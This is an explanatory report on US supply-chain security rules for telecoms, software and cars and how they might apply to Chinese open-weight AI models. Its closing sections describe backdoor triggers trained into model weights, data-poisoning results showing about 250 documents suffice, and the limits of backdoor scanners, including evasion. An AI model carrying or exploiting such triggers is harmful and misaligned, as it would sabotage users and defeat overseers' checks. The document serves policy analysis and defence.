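# Supply-chain security rules for AI model weights and limits on which models organisations may use

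## Model weights and how organisations obtain them

Supply-chain security rules for AI models limit which models an organisation may buy or use, based on who made them or which government has power over the maker. Governments have long kept distrusted suppliers' telecoms equipment, software and vehicle parts out of sensitive places, often without having found a fault in any particular product. Since 2025 they have begun to treat AI models, especially Chinese ones, the same way. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that the US Congress ordered the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek out of Pentagon systems, and that seven senators cited the removal of Huawei's network equipment when they urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models.

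Unlike routers or car parts, many of the Chinese models in dispute are given away by their developers. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models under their licences. A closed model's weights stay on servers that its developer controls, and customers use the model over the internet. A rule against "using" a model has to cover both cases.

### What a weights file contains

A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations. Software turns text into numbers, and each layer of the model multiplies the numbers it receives by a large table of other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes them on. The last layer produces a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. In its simplest form, a layer computes $y = f(Wx + b)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output, $f$ is a fixed function, and $W$ and $b$ are weights. The weights start as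 random values, and training adjusts them little by little until the model's predictions fit its training text. The developer then saves them to disk as a weights file. The file contains labelled numbers, so a programmer cannot find out what the model will do by reading it, as they could with source code.

The size of the file is roughly the number of weights times the space each one takes. A model with eight billion weights at two bytes each fills about 16 gigabytes, which a good desktop computer can handle. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, according to *The ATOM Report*, a survey of who uses open models (Lambert and Brand, 2026). At one byte each, they fill about 671 gigabytes, and running the model takes a server with several specialised chips.

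The file does nothing until other software acts on it. Architecture code specifies the number of layers and the order of the calculations. A tokenizer cuts text into fragments, called tokens, and gives each a number; with the wrong tokenizer, the model produces gibberish. A loader reads the weights from disk into memory, and serving software receives users' requests, runs the calculations and returns the answers. Developers usually publish the tokenizer and the architecture details along with the weights. The loader and serving software often come from open-source projects unconnected to the model's developer, so a company running a Chinese model may be running very little other Chinese software.

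The download also comes with a licence, which can bind the user to a contract even when the model is free. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, set stricter terms for Kimi K3. Sharma notes that large hosting businesses must negotiate a separate agreement with the company. Seth Hays, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), objects to Chinese licences that borrow wording from Chinese regulation and send disputes to Chinese courts.

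### Four routes to a model

The most familiar route is the developer's own hosted service, either a chat application or an API (a connection through which one program sends requests to another). The developer receives everything the user sends, because the text has to reach its servers for the model to process it, though a contract may limit what the developer keeps. The developer can also replace the model without changing its name, tighten the filters or switch the service off, and a government with power over the developer can make it do so. According to the National Law Review, the US Commerce Department did this to Anthropic, an American developer, on 12 June 2026, with an unpublished letter that required export licences before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access to Fable returned on 1 July. In the meantime, customers could only switch to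 something else, because users of a hosted service hold no copy of the model. They can inspect only its inputs and outputs.

When a model's weights are open, companies other than the developer can host it. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts, more than 40 providers offered the same DeepSeek model at the end of November 2026, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. The host sees the customer's data, but the developer sees it only if the host passes it on. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer-service agent, says it runs its Chinese models only through approved providers based in the United States. The developer cannot alter or recall the host's copy, although a licence like Kimi K3's gives it some control over large hosts. The host may compress the model to save money, move to a newer version or drop it, in which case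 the customer can look for another host with the same weights. The customer can download and test the published file, but has to trust the host to run that file unaltered.

Self-hosting removes that doubt. An organisation downloads the weights, usually from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and runs them on machines it owns or rents. Its data stays on those machines, where nobody else can reach it except perhaps the cloud company that rents them out. No outsider can change the model or take it away. The organisation can check that its copy matches the published one, examine the accompanying code and run any test it likes. It usually cannot examine the training data, which few developers release. It also has no control over future releases. Sharma argues that the user's real dependence is on the improved release it does not yet have, and she notes that the Chinese government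 is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its laboratories' most advanced models.

A model is hardest to see when it comes inside a vendor's product, such as a coding tool or a support desk, because the vendor chooses the model. Cursor, an AI coding tool, offers a model of its own that its maker built on a version of Kimi. Both the vendor and whoever hosts the model for it see the buyer's data. The vendor can also swap one model for another without the buyer noticing. Lindy, a start-up that sells AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, a change its chief executive said saves millions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Its customers had no part in the decision to move them from an American model to a Chinese one. A buyer can inspect only what the vendor discloses, and the vendor may itself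 rely on another vendor.

### Models made from other models

Few organisations use published weights unchanged. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new material, such as a law firm's documents, which changes some or all of its weights. Sometimes the result is a small add-on file, called an adapter, that works only with the original weights. Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same design without further training, in the simplest case by averaging the corresponding numbers. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the file to about a quarter of its size but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

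In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so the new model can pick up the first one's abilities without containing any of its weights. A model can also start from one model's weights and be trained on another's outputs. Lambert and Brand's list of the most downloaded models includes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training a Llama model, from the American company Meta, on outputs of its own R1. National projects also build on models from other countries. According to the National Law Review, the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think builds on Qwen, and Singapore's SEA-LION has moved to a Qwen base.

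### How much American firms use Chinese models

The most direct evidence on American firms comes from OpenRouter, where Chinese models accounted for a record 58% of the tokens those firms processed in mid-July 2026 (Fortune, 2026). *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a chart note from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), reports that this share was under 10% in early 2025, tripled between mid-January and July 2026, first passed the American models' share in March, and briefly reached 63% in the first week of July. The Decoder, citing CNBC, gives lower figures, with Chinese models above 30% of OpenRouter traffic in every week from 8 February 2026 and peaking at 46%, compared with an average of 11% the year before. The exact level is uncertain, but both sets of figures show a steep rise.

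Newer figures exist only for the platform as a whole, with users from every country. In the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, Chinese models handled 165.94 trillion of the platform's 252 trillion tokens, or about 66%, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026). A week earlier they handled 111.16 trillion of 210 trillion, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Most of the increase in Chinese volume came from a single DeepSeek model, which rose from 65 to 100 trillion tokens. Both counts include only the nine most-used models, so the Chinese share is a minimum. For the same reason, etnet's ratio of Chinese to American volume (11.9 to 1) leaves out about 72 trillion tokens that went to lower-ranked models.

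Token counts are also a poor guide to how many people use a model, because a program that feeds it whole code repositories all night uses far more tokens than an office full of people asking questions. OpenRouter states that its rankings measure neither users nor spending. Its count of requests looks more even than its count of tokens. In the week beginning 19 October 2026, the five Chinese developers it lists by name had about 46% of requests between them. But free offers explain little of the Chinese lead, since free Chinese models account for only about a tenth of traffic, according to JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, an analysis of a year of the platform's data.

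The larger problem is that OpenRouter's data leaves out firms that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and firms that run Chinese weights on their own machines. Omitting the first group makes the Chinese share look too high, omitting the second makes it look too low, and nobody has published the numbers needed to work out the net effect. The 58% therefore describes American firms that buy through one marketplace, where price matters a lot, and not all American business use. The totals for each model also don't show whether a request went to a server in Hangzhou or in Virginia. And some Chinese models are closed. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reported that Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max, its flagship of November 2026.

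Downloads are the usual measure for open weights. Lambert and Brand count 942.1 million downloads of Qwen models from Hugging Face up to March 2026, about twice the figure for Meta's Llama. *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell* (王, 2026), published by the Chinese state outlet China.org.cn, reports a Hugging Face figure of about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads for 2026 alone, as of August. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion in six months in Fortune the same week. These totals differ partly because Lambert and Brand follow only some 1,500 mainstream language models, while Hugging Face's figure leaves out other download sites.

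None of these figures is a count of users. In Lambert and Brand's data, a download is any request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model every hour adds a download each time, while a bank that downloads a large model once and runs it for two years adds only one. Models with fewer than ten billion weights make up about three-quarters of the total. The figures group models by the location of the developer's headquarters and do not show where the downloader is. Estimates of the Chinese share of Hugging Face downloads also differ between studies. CEPA cites research by MIT and Hugging Face that found 17.1%, just ahead of the American 15.8%, whereas Hugging Face's spring report (2026) gives 41% for the previous year.

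Counts of derived models are a better guide to what people build on. Lambert and Brand found that 69% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in February 2026 descended from Qwen, up from 1% in January 2024. They rely on a label in which the uploader names the parent model, and they exclude simple format conversions and models with five downloads or fewer. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts more broadly, including re-uploads, merges and datasets, and puts the Chinese share at 43% to 51% in each quarter since mid-2025. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's August report, gives a total of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 more appearing every day.

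These counts omit versions that companies fine-tune and keep to themselves, as well as models inside vendors' products. The most quoted statistic about American companies is that as many as 80% of start-ups rely on Chinese open weights, which according to CEPA is an estimate by venture capitalists. The evidence supports heavy and rising use, but a regulator could not use it to identify the users or soundly estimate how many there are.

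Equipment law has usually dealt with purchased goods, such as a router in a rack, which an inspector could find and a technician could remove. Sharma writes that model weights "cannot be embargoed like equipment or ripped out like radios". An organisation can acquire a model without a seller, invoice or shipment, then copy it to a thousand machines in an afternoon. What happens when governments apply law written for purchased equipment to a file that anyone can copy free of charge?

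## How supply-chain security rules work in telecoms, software and cars

Since 2018, the US Congress, the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, have each created their own restrictions on distrusted suppliers, and a company can be subject to several at once.

Anyone drafting such a rule has to settle six matters. The first two are which suppliers it covers, identified by name or by their ties to a foreign government, and which products. The third is which dealings it restricts, since a ban on federal purchases still lets private buyers purchase the products, and a ban on sales doesn't affect people who already own them. The fourth is who determines that a risk exists, and the fifth is which exceptions to allow, as there are always some. The sixth is who checks products for restricted parts, which is usually left to the companies that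 buy or sell the products.

| Regime | Supplier | Item | Dealings restricted | Finding of risk | Exceptions | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 (2018) | Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese firms | Telecoms and video surveillance equipment and services | Federal purchases; federal contracts with firms that use the equipment | Congress, in the statute | Roaming and similar links; equipment that cannot route or see user data; waivers | Contractors, by reasonable inquiry |
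| FCC Covered List | Named firms; all foreign makers of drones and routers | Communications equipment and services | FCC approval of new devices; purchases with federal subsidies | Another government body | Conditional approvals; toy drones | Applicants for FCC approval |
| FASCSA orders | Any supplier an order names | Products and services in federal systems | Federal purchases; continued use in federal systems | A council of agencies, then a senior official | Waivers | Agencies and contractors |
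| ICTS rules, one supplier (Kaspersky, 2024) | Kaspersky and its affiliates | Antivirus and other cybersecurity products | Sales, resale and updates | Commerce, after reviewing the supplier | Training, advice and threat reports | Kaspersky and its resellers |
| ICTS rules, whole class (connected vehicles, 2025) | Anyone China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over | Connectivity hardware and software; automated-driving software | Importing parts; importing or selling cars | Commerce, for the whole class | Open-source software, firmware, older code; authorisations | Carmakers and importers, by declaration |

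### Telecoms equipment: Section 889 and the Covered List

Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 is the simplest of these rules, because Congress made the main decisions in the statute itself. It named five Chinese companies: Huawei and ZTE, which make network equipment; Hytera, which makes two-way radios; and Hikvision and Dahua, which make surveillance cameras. No agency has to find that a particular Huawei router is dangerous, and Huawei gets no hearing to argue that the router is safe. Huawei sued, claiming that Congress had punished it without a trial, and a federal court in Texas rejected the claim in 2020.

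Contractors call the section's two halves Part A and Part B. Part A, in force since August 2019, bars agencies from buying equipment or services that depend on the five companies' products for a substantial or essential component. Part B, which took effect a year later, bars agencies from signing, extending or renewing a contract with a company that relies on such equipment in its own business, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the federal work. A furniture maker could lose an Army contract for desks because its warehouse network uses a Huawei switch.

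Both halves exempt services that connect to someone else's network, such as roaming, and equipment that can neither route user traffic nor inspect its contents. To check whether it uses restricted equipment, a contractor makes a reasonable inquiry, which means searching the information it already has about who made its equipment. It doesn't have to commission an audit. A contractor with poor records can therefore truthfully report that it found no restricted equipment even if some is running in its network.

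Most devices that use radio need authorisation from the FCC before companies can sell them in the United States, and the FCC refuses to authorise new equipment on its Covered List. Carriers also may not spend certain federal subsidies on listed equipment. A listing does not by itself require anyone to switch off equipment they already own.

The FCC relies on other bodies to judge the danger. Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, it must list a product once one of several such bodies has determined that the product poses an unacceptable risk to national security. The FCC (2026) did this with Digitalsystem Technology, a company that wanted to provide international telecoms services. In April 2026 a committee of the Justice, Homeland Security and War departments recommended that the FCC deny the company's application. The committee argued that hostile actors in China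 and Hong Kong could exploit the services, and that the company's changing answers made it too unreliable for a mitigation agreement (a deal in which a supplier accepts safeguards in return for permission). On 7 July the FCC denied the application, and its security bureau treated the committee's recommendation as the determination that required a listing.

The list has become much broader since March 2021, when its first entries named the same five companies as Section 889. In December 2025 the FCC added drones and critical drone parts from every foreign country, and in March 2026 it added all foreign-made routers. A router from Finland now needs a conditional approval from the War or Homeland Security department, as does one from Shenzhen. Toy drones are exempt. Drones that the Pentagon has cleared, or that count as domestic under federal purchasing rules, are also exempt until January 2027.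 Listing products by place of production means the government doesn't have to investigate each manufacturer, but it also covers companies with no tie to a hostile government.

### FASCSA orders and the Acronis case

Section 889 took an act of Congress, but the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets officials impose a similar restriction by order. An exclusion order stops agencies from buying a supplier's products, and a removal order requires them to remove those they already have. FASCSA grew out of a 2017 directive that barred federal agencies from using Kaspersky's antivirus products.

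The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the procedure in an article on Mondaq. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, whose members come from several agencies, investigates a supplier and sends a recommendation to the officials responsible for the systems concerned. The Director of National Intelligence decides for intelligence systems, the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies' systems and the Secretary of Defense for military systems. Each may adopt, change or decline the recommendation. The council also notifies the supplier, which normally has 30 days to respond, and the officials can act as soon as that period ends. They publish the order but not the recommendation. The supplier has 60 days from notice of the order to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the Pentagon has a separate power over suppliers to its own sensitive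 systems.

Nobody issued a FASCSA order for almost seven years. On 15 September 2025 the Director of National Intelligence published the first, against Acronis, a Swiss company that sells cybersecurity and data-protection products. The order bars intelligence agencies from buying from Acronis or its affiliates, and it requires Acronis products to be removed from those agencies' systems and from systems that hold certain classified intelligence. According to the order, it took effect on 11 July, two months before it was published.

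The published text contains no findings or reasons, although people with access to a restricted intelligence network can see more. Switzerland is not on the Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries, so outsiders cannot infer from the company's nationality what the government feared. The case is therefore a poor guide to the evidence a future order would need, but it shows that the government can exclude a supplier from a friendly country without a public explanation.

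Three days after publication, the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's central purchasing, removed Acronis from its online catalogue. Federal contractors whose contracts contain the relevant clause must watch for new orders and make a reasonable inquiry into whether they use the named products. They must report a prohibited product within three business days and describe their countermeasures within ten more. Mayer Brown expected the order to lead other regulators, including the FCC, to get involved. But the FCC's list of July 2026 does not include Acronis, so exclusion under one regime does not reliably lead to exclusion under another.

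### Executive Order 13873 and the ICTS rules

All the restrictions described so far depend on federal purchasing, federal subsidies or an FCC approval. Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019, allows the Commerce Department to block transactions between private parties. Its legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president who declares a national emergency over a foreign threat prohibit transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. Trump declared an emergency over foreign technology in American networks, and presidents of both parties have since renewed it.

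The ICTS rules set out the procedure for carrying out the order. According to the copy on CustomsMobile, they define information and communications technology and services (ICTS) as hardware, software and services meant mainly to process, store, retrieve or communicate information electronically. An ICTS transaction is "any acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of ICTS. This includes continuing activities such as software updates and hosting apps for download.

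Companies tried to narrow this definition in early 2021, when they commented on an interim version of the rules. The Commerce Department responded in the final version, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, published in the Federal Register in December 2024. Some companies wanted the department to drop the word "use", or to exclude research and testing. It refused and left the word undefined to avoid excluding any risky uses. Others proposed that "dealing in" technology should require a financial transaction. The department refused that too, because some services, such as virus detection, are free, and it added "receiving" and "licensing" to the definition. It also defined importation to include electronic transmission, so an ICTS transaction doesn't require a physical shipment.

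The supplier test is almost as wide. It covers companies with their headquarters, main place of business or registration in a foreign adversary's territory, as well as companies elsewhere that such persons control through shares, board seats, contracts or informal arrangements. A controlling interest counts even if the holder never uses it. A company that only maintains or updates a product also counts as its supplier. Employing Chinese citizens does not by itself make a company Chinese for this purpose. In early 2026 the listed foreign adversaries were China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The transaction must also involve one of several listed kinds of technology or infrastructure, including artificial intelligence.

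Commerce can act only if the transaction poses an "undue or unacceptable risk", a phrase that covers three possibilities:

1. an undue risk of sabotage or subversion of information technology in the United States;
2. an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy;
3. any other unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of people in the United States or American citizens abroad.

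The third possibility is broad enough to cover most of what the first two leave out. The rules list factors to weigh, including the supplier's ties to a foreign military, the sensitivity of the data, the likelihood and severity of harm, and whether safeguards could reduce the risk. But they set no minimum probability of harm, and Commerce does not have to find a flaw in the product; a foreign government's power to compel the supplier can be enough.

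Commerce can apply the test to one transaction or supplier at a time. The Secretary of Commerce opens a review, records an assessment and gives other agencies 21 days to comment. If the Secretary still sees an unacceptable risk, the department writes an initial determination, which explains the risk and proposes a ban or safeguards. Other agencies get another 21 days' notice before Commerce sends the determination to the parties. If the users are unknown, Commerce can choose to send it only to the company whose technology is under review. The recipients have 30 days to dispute the findings or propose their own safeguards, but they have no right to see the government's evidence. Commerce then asks the other agencies to agree and treats no reply within 14 days as consent. It normally has 180 days from the initial determination to issue a final one, which prohibits the transaction, permits it,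 or permits it with agreed safeguards. The Secretary can depart from these steps if following all of them would probably cause extraordinary harm to national security.

The other method is a rule for a whole class of transactions. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the ICTS programme within the Commerce Department, describes this as a power to set criteria for including particular technologies in the order's prohibitions. Commerce makes the finding of risk once, after public comment, and doesn't have to examine each supplier. Every company in the industry then has to work out whether any of its suppliers fall under the prohibition.

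The penalties are the same either way. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A deliberate violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. For free software, the transaction value is zero, so the fixed sum would normally be the civil maximum.

### The Kaspersky ban

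Commerce issued its first final determination under these rules in June 2024, against Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. Antivirus software has to read nearly every file on a computer and accept frequent updates from its maker. Commerce reasoned that the Russian government could compel Kaspersky to hand over customers' data, send out malicious code or withhold updates. Kaspersky replied that the decision rested on theoretical concerns and the political climate rather than a full evaluation of its products. It had offered to let an independent party check them, but Commerce concluded that no safeguard would be enough while the company remained under Russian jurisdiction.

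The ban took effect in two stages. From 20 July 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements to supply cybersecurity or antivirus products in the United States or to Americans. From 29 September, it could no longer send updates to existing customers, and other companies could no longer resell its software or build it into their own products. Training, advice and reports on threats remained legal. The Commerce Department told existing customers that they would face no penalty for continuing to use the software.

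Although the ICTS rules cover "use", Commerce restricted only the supplier, not its customers. It did not need to restrict customers because antivirus software that no longer receives updates soon stops recognising new threats. That gave customers a good reason to replace it, even without inspections.

### The connected vehicles rule

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first rule to ban a whole class of transactions. *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) has the same title as the general rules but covers only cars. The Bureau argued that China and Russia can force companies under their jurisdiction to hand over data and encryption keys or to plant hidden access in software updates. Modern cars have cameras, microphones, a location system and an internet connection, so such access could let a foreign government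 collect data on drivers or interfere with cars remotely.

The Bureau first considered six vehicle systems and settled on two. The rule covers the hardware and software of vehicle connectivity systems, which send, receive or process radio signals above 450 megahertz, including mobile data, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. It covers only the software of automated driving systems, which can do all the driving for a sustained period. The rule excludes vehicles that weigh more than 10,000 pounds fully loaded. It also excludes firmware, which is software written mainly to control a particular piece of hardware.

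eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), part of the government's online edition of its regulations, sets different deadlines for different types of product. The software ban applies to cars from model year 2027. The hardware ban starts with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts that belong to no model year. From model year 2027, carmakers that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over also may not sell cars containing the covered technology in the United States, even if all of that technology comes from somewhere else.

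For everyone else, the rule prohibits only "knowing" imports and sales, but a company that deliberately avoids finding out counts as knowing. A carmaker must send the Bureau a declaration of conformity at least 60 days before it first imports or sells each new model year. It must certify that no restricted supplier designed, developed, made or supplied the covered software, and that it has investigated its supply chain. It must also be able to produce records that identify the author, date, component name and supplier of every proprietary addition to the software. Importers of connectivity hardware file similar declarations. If nothing important has changed by the following year, a company can confirm its old declaration. Companies must keep their records for ten years.

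The Bureau refused to exempt software whose share of Chinese code fell below a set threshold, because companies could add other code to shrink that share. It also doubted that anyone could measure the share sensibly, whether by bit, line or command. Instead, a single Chinese component makes a whole automated driving suite count as Chinese.

Carmakers objected that nobody could trace who had written code that had built up over many years. The Bureau responded by exempting components that existed before 17 March 2026, provided no company with ties to a foreign adversary maintained or changed them afterwards. Companies then rushed to move code out of Chinese control before the deadline. Jacobs, in *US bans Chinese software from connected cars, triggering a major industry overhaul*, described suppliers moving engineering teams out of China and an Ohio company, Eagle Wireless, buying code from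 the Chinese module maker Quectel. Such a sale changes who will write future code but leaves the existing code as it was. Jacobs also reported that suppliers were reluctant to share source code, so carmakers were certifying software they could not read.

A company that cannot meet the rule can seek an authorisation. General authorisations are open to any company that meets their published conditions, except companies with Chinese or Russian owners and any others the Bureau has ruled out. A specific authorisation covers particular transactions by one applicant. The applicant explains what the Chinese or Russian supplier contributes and how the applicant will limit that government's influence. The Bureau aims to decide within 90 days and does not publish its decisions. It may require outside audits, security standards or changes in corporate governance.

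At first, only carmakers and hardware importers could apply. On 18 June 2026 the Bureau created an Approved Supplier Registry, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Establishes Approved Supplier Registry Under Connected Vehicles Rule*. Suppliers can now seek approval for a product themselves, and any eligible carmaker may then use that product but must still declare it. If the Bureau removes the supplier from the registry, the prohibition applies again. Mondaq's *BIS Issues New General Authorization 3, Creating A “Trusted Supplier” Program* reports that earlier specific authorisations were limited in time and carried heavy conditions. A reviewed component that many customers can share is much easier for a carmaker to plan around than an individual permission.

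American brands need these permissions too. *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported in June that Ford had asked to keep importing its Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China. In December, *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026) traced the problem to software installed in China.

Because the decisions are secret, it is hard to tell from the results how the rule is applied. *Off-highway machines could fall foul of Connected Vehicle Rule* (Power Progress, 2026) reports that Polestar and Volvo both belong to the Chinese group Geely, but only Polestar faces a ban on its 2027 models. The magazine infers that the government cares more about how a brand develops its software than about who owns it. But under the rule's text, Chinese ownership alone is enough to bar a carmaker, and an unpublished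 authorisation would explain Volvo's position equally well. Some legislators want to tighten the ownership test further. *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, July 2026) describes a bill with ownership thresholds that could catch carmakers based outside China.

### The vehicle rule's exclusion for open-source software

The vehicle rule does not cover open-source software, and the wording of this exclusion matters for AI. The rule describes open-source software as "software for which the human-readable source code is available in its entirety" and which users can use, study, reuse, modify, enhance and redistribute. The exclusion no longer applies if someone has "modified [it] for proprietary purposes and not redistributed or shared" the result. A carmaker may therefore install a public program that Chinese engineers wrote, but if it changes the program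 for commercial reasons and does not share the changes, on a plain reading the program's Chinese origin counts again.

During the public consultation, companies asked whether Chinese or Russian changes to open-source code would bring it under the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security declined to decide this by where contributors live. It said it could not judge individual contributors and preferred to rely on the openness of the code to expose sabotage. This reasoning depends on people other than the author being able to read the code and notice problems, so it is a stronger reason to trust published source code, whoever wrote it, than to trust anything people can download but not read.

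The Bureau took most of its definition from the 2019 defence authorisation act and added the words "in its entirety", citing advances in AI and the way AI developers had come to use the term "open-source". The addition excludes software whose maker publishes only part of the source code. The rule does not define the complete source code of an AI model or specify whether it includes the model's weights.

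The exclusion also applies only to the vehicle rule. The general ICTS rules contain no exception for open-source software, so Commerce could review a transaction involving freely published software under the same test as one involving a commercial product. In a future class rule for AI models, Commerce could write a narrower exclusion or include none.

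## What risks a weights file can carry

Before the Commerce Department can restrict a product under the ICTS rules, it has to explain what the risk is. With a Chinese AI model, that could mean any of five dangers:

1. The developer receives the data that users send to the model, and its government can demand to see it.
2. The download contains malicious code that runs on the user's machine.
3. Someone has trained the model to misbehave when a particular word, phrase or subject, called a trigger, comes up.
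4. The model is insecure for ordinary reasons, for example because outsiders can easily trick it or because it writes unsafe code.
5. The user comes to depend on a supplier that may withhold its next release.

A remedy for one of these risks can be useless against another. Self-hosting stops data from reaching the developer, but a trigger in the weights works equally well wherever the model is hosted.

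### Data sent to the developer

Self-hosting removes this risk. Weights are numbers and cannot open a network connection, so data leaves the user's machines only if other software sends it. Using an American host also keeps the data from reaching a Chinese developer.

DeepSeek's known data problems have been in its hosted service and its app. VentureBeat lists a database that the security firm Wiz found exposed in January 2025 and flaws that another firm, NowSecure, found in the iPhone app. Neither problem affects a company that runs DeepSeek's weights itself. An American service could have the same problems, but with a Chinese service, the Chinese government has legal power over the company holding the data. A rule concerned only with data could therefore ban DeepSeek's app and API but allow its weights.

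### Malicious code in the download

A model download can contain code as well as weights. Files in Python's pickle format, an older way of saving models, can include instructions that the computer runs when it opens them, and a malicious uploader can use these to steal passwords or install other software. The newer safetensors format prevents this by storing only numbers and their labels. Some models also need their own architecture code, which the loader runs if the user allows it.

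Self-hosting brings this risk onto the user's own machines, whereas a company that uses a hosted model leaves the loading to the host. But this is the easiest of the five dangers to deal with, because programmers can read code. A careful user picks a safetensors file, reads any extra code and first loads the model on an isolated machine. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, downloaded the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports no malicious code, though it doesn't describe a search for any.

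Anyone can upload an altered copy of any open-weight model, so this danger is not specific to Chinese developers. A stranger's re-upload of an American model deserves more suspicion than the official file from DeepSeek.

### Triggers trained into the weights

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behaviour, unlike a backdoor in a router, which is a hidden way in. The model works normally until a trigger appears in its input, and then it does what the attacker trained it to do. Since a model can only produce output, the damage depends on what people and programs do with that output. A sabotaged answer in a chat might mislead one reader, but a model acting as an agent with permission to send emails and run programs could do far more harm.

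A developer can train a backdoor into its own model. An outsider can try to add one by publishing documents on public websites that developers copy into their training data, which is known as poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that poisoning depends on the number of malicious documents rather than their share of the training data. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed share, which would make large models very hard to poison. Most of the 2025 team worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

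Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The intended backdoor would make a model produce gibberish when a trigger appeared in its input. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text.

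The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught a version of Meta's Llama to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

These experiments are far from demonstrating sabotage of a commercial product. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complicated behaviours, such as an agent taking a harmful action in a particular setting, need more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model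 switch from English to German. The largest model they trained was about one-fiftieth the size of DeepSeek-R1.

The poisoning result applies to any developer that trains on the public web, so an American model could contain a trigger that its developer doesn't know about. A rule based on the developer's nationality would miss that trigger, though it can address the possibility that a government orders a developer to plant one. Because the developer controls its own training data, it would not need to slip in 250 documents unnoticed, and nothing in the research suggests that it would find planting a trigger difficult.

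There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a government planting a trigger in a released model. That is only mildly reassuring, because published government tests have mostly measured other things. CAISI describes each benchmark it ran on GLM-5.2, and none tests for triggers.

Self-hosting doesn't remove a backdoor already in the weights, but it gives the user some defences. The developer can't add a new backdoor to a copy the user already has. The user can also scan the weights and keep the model away from sensitive systems.

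### Whether a scan can find a trigger

Scanning would solve much of the problem if it worked reliably. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. The scanner relies on the fact that models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It gets the model to produce text, looks for recurring fragments, and checks whether any of them makes the model behave suspiciously.

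According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produced the same output, missing about one in eight, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. The models tested had at most 14 billion weights. An attacker who knows how the scanner works might train a backdoor to evade it.

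*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a backdoored model will reveal its trigger. The experiment used a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in a fictional series, such as Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. The experiment covered only one model, but it suggests that a scanner may find very little evidence of a backdoor when the trigger is a subject or a tone rather than a fixed phrase.

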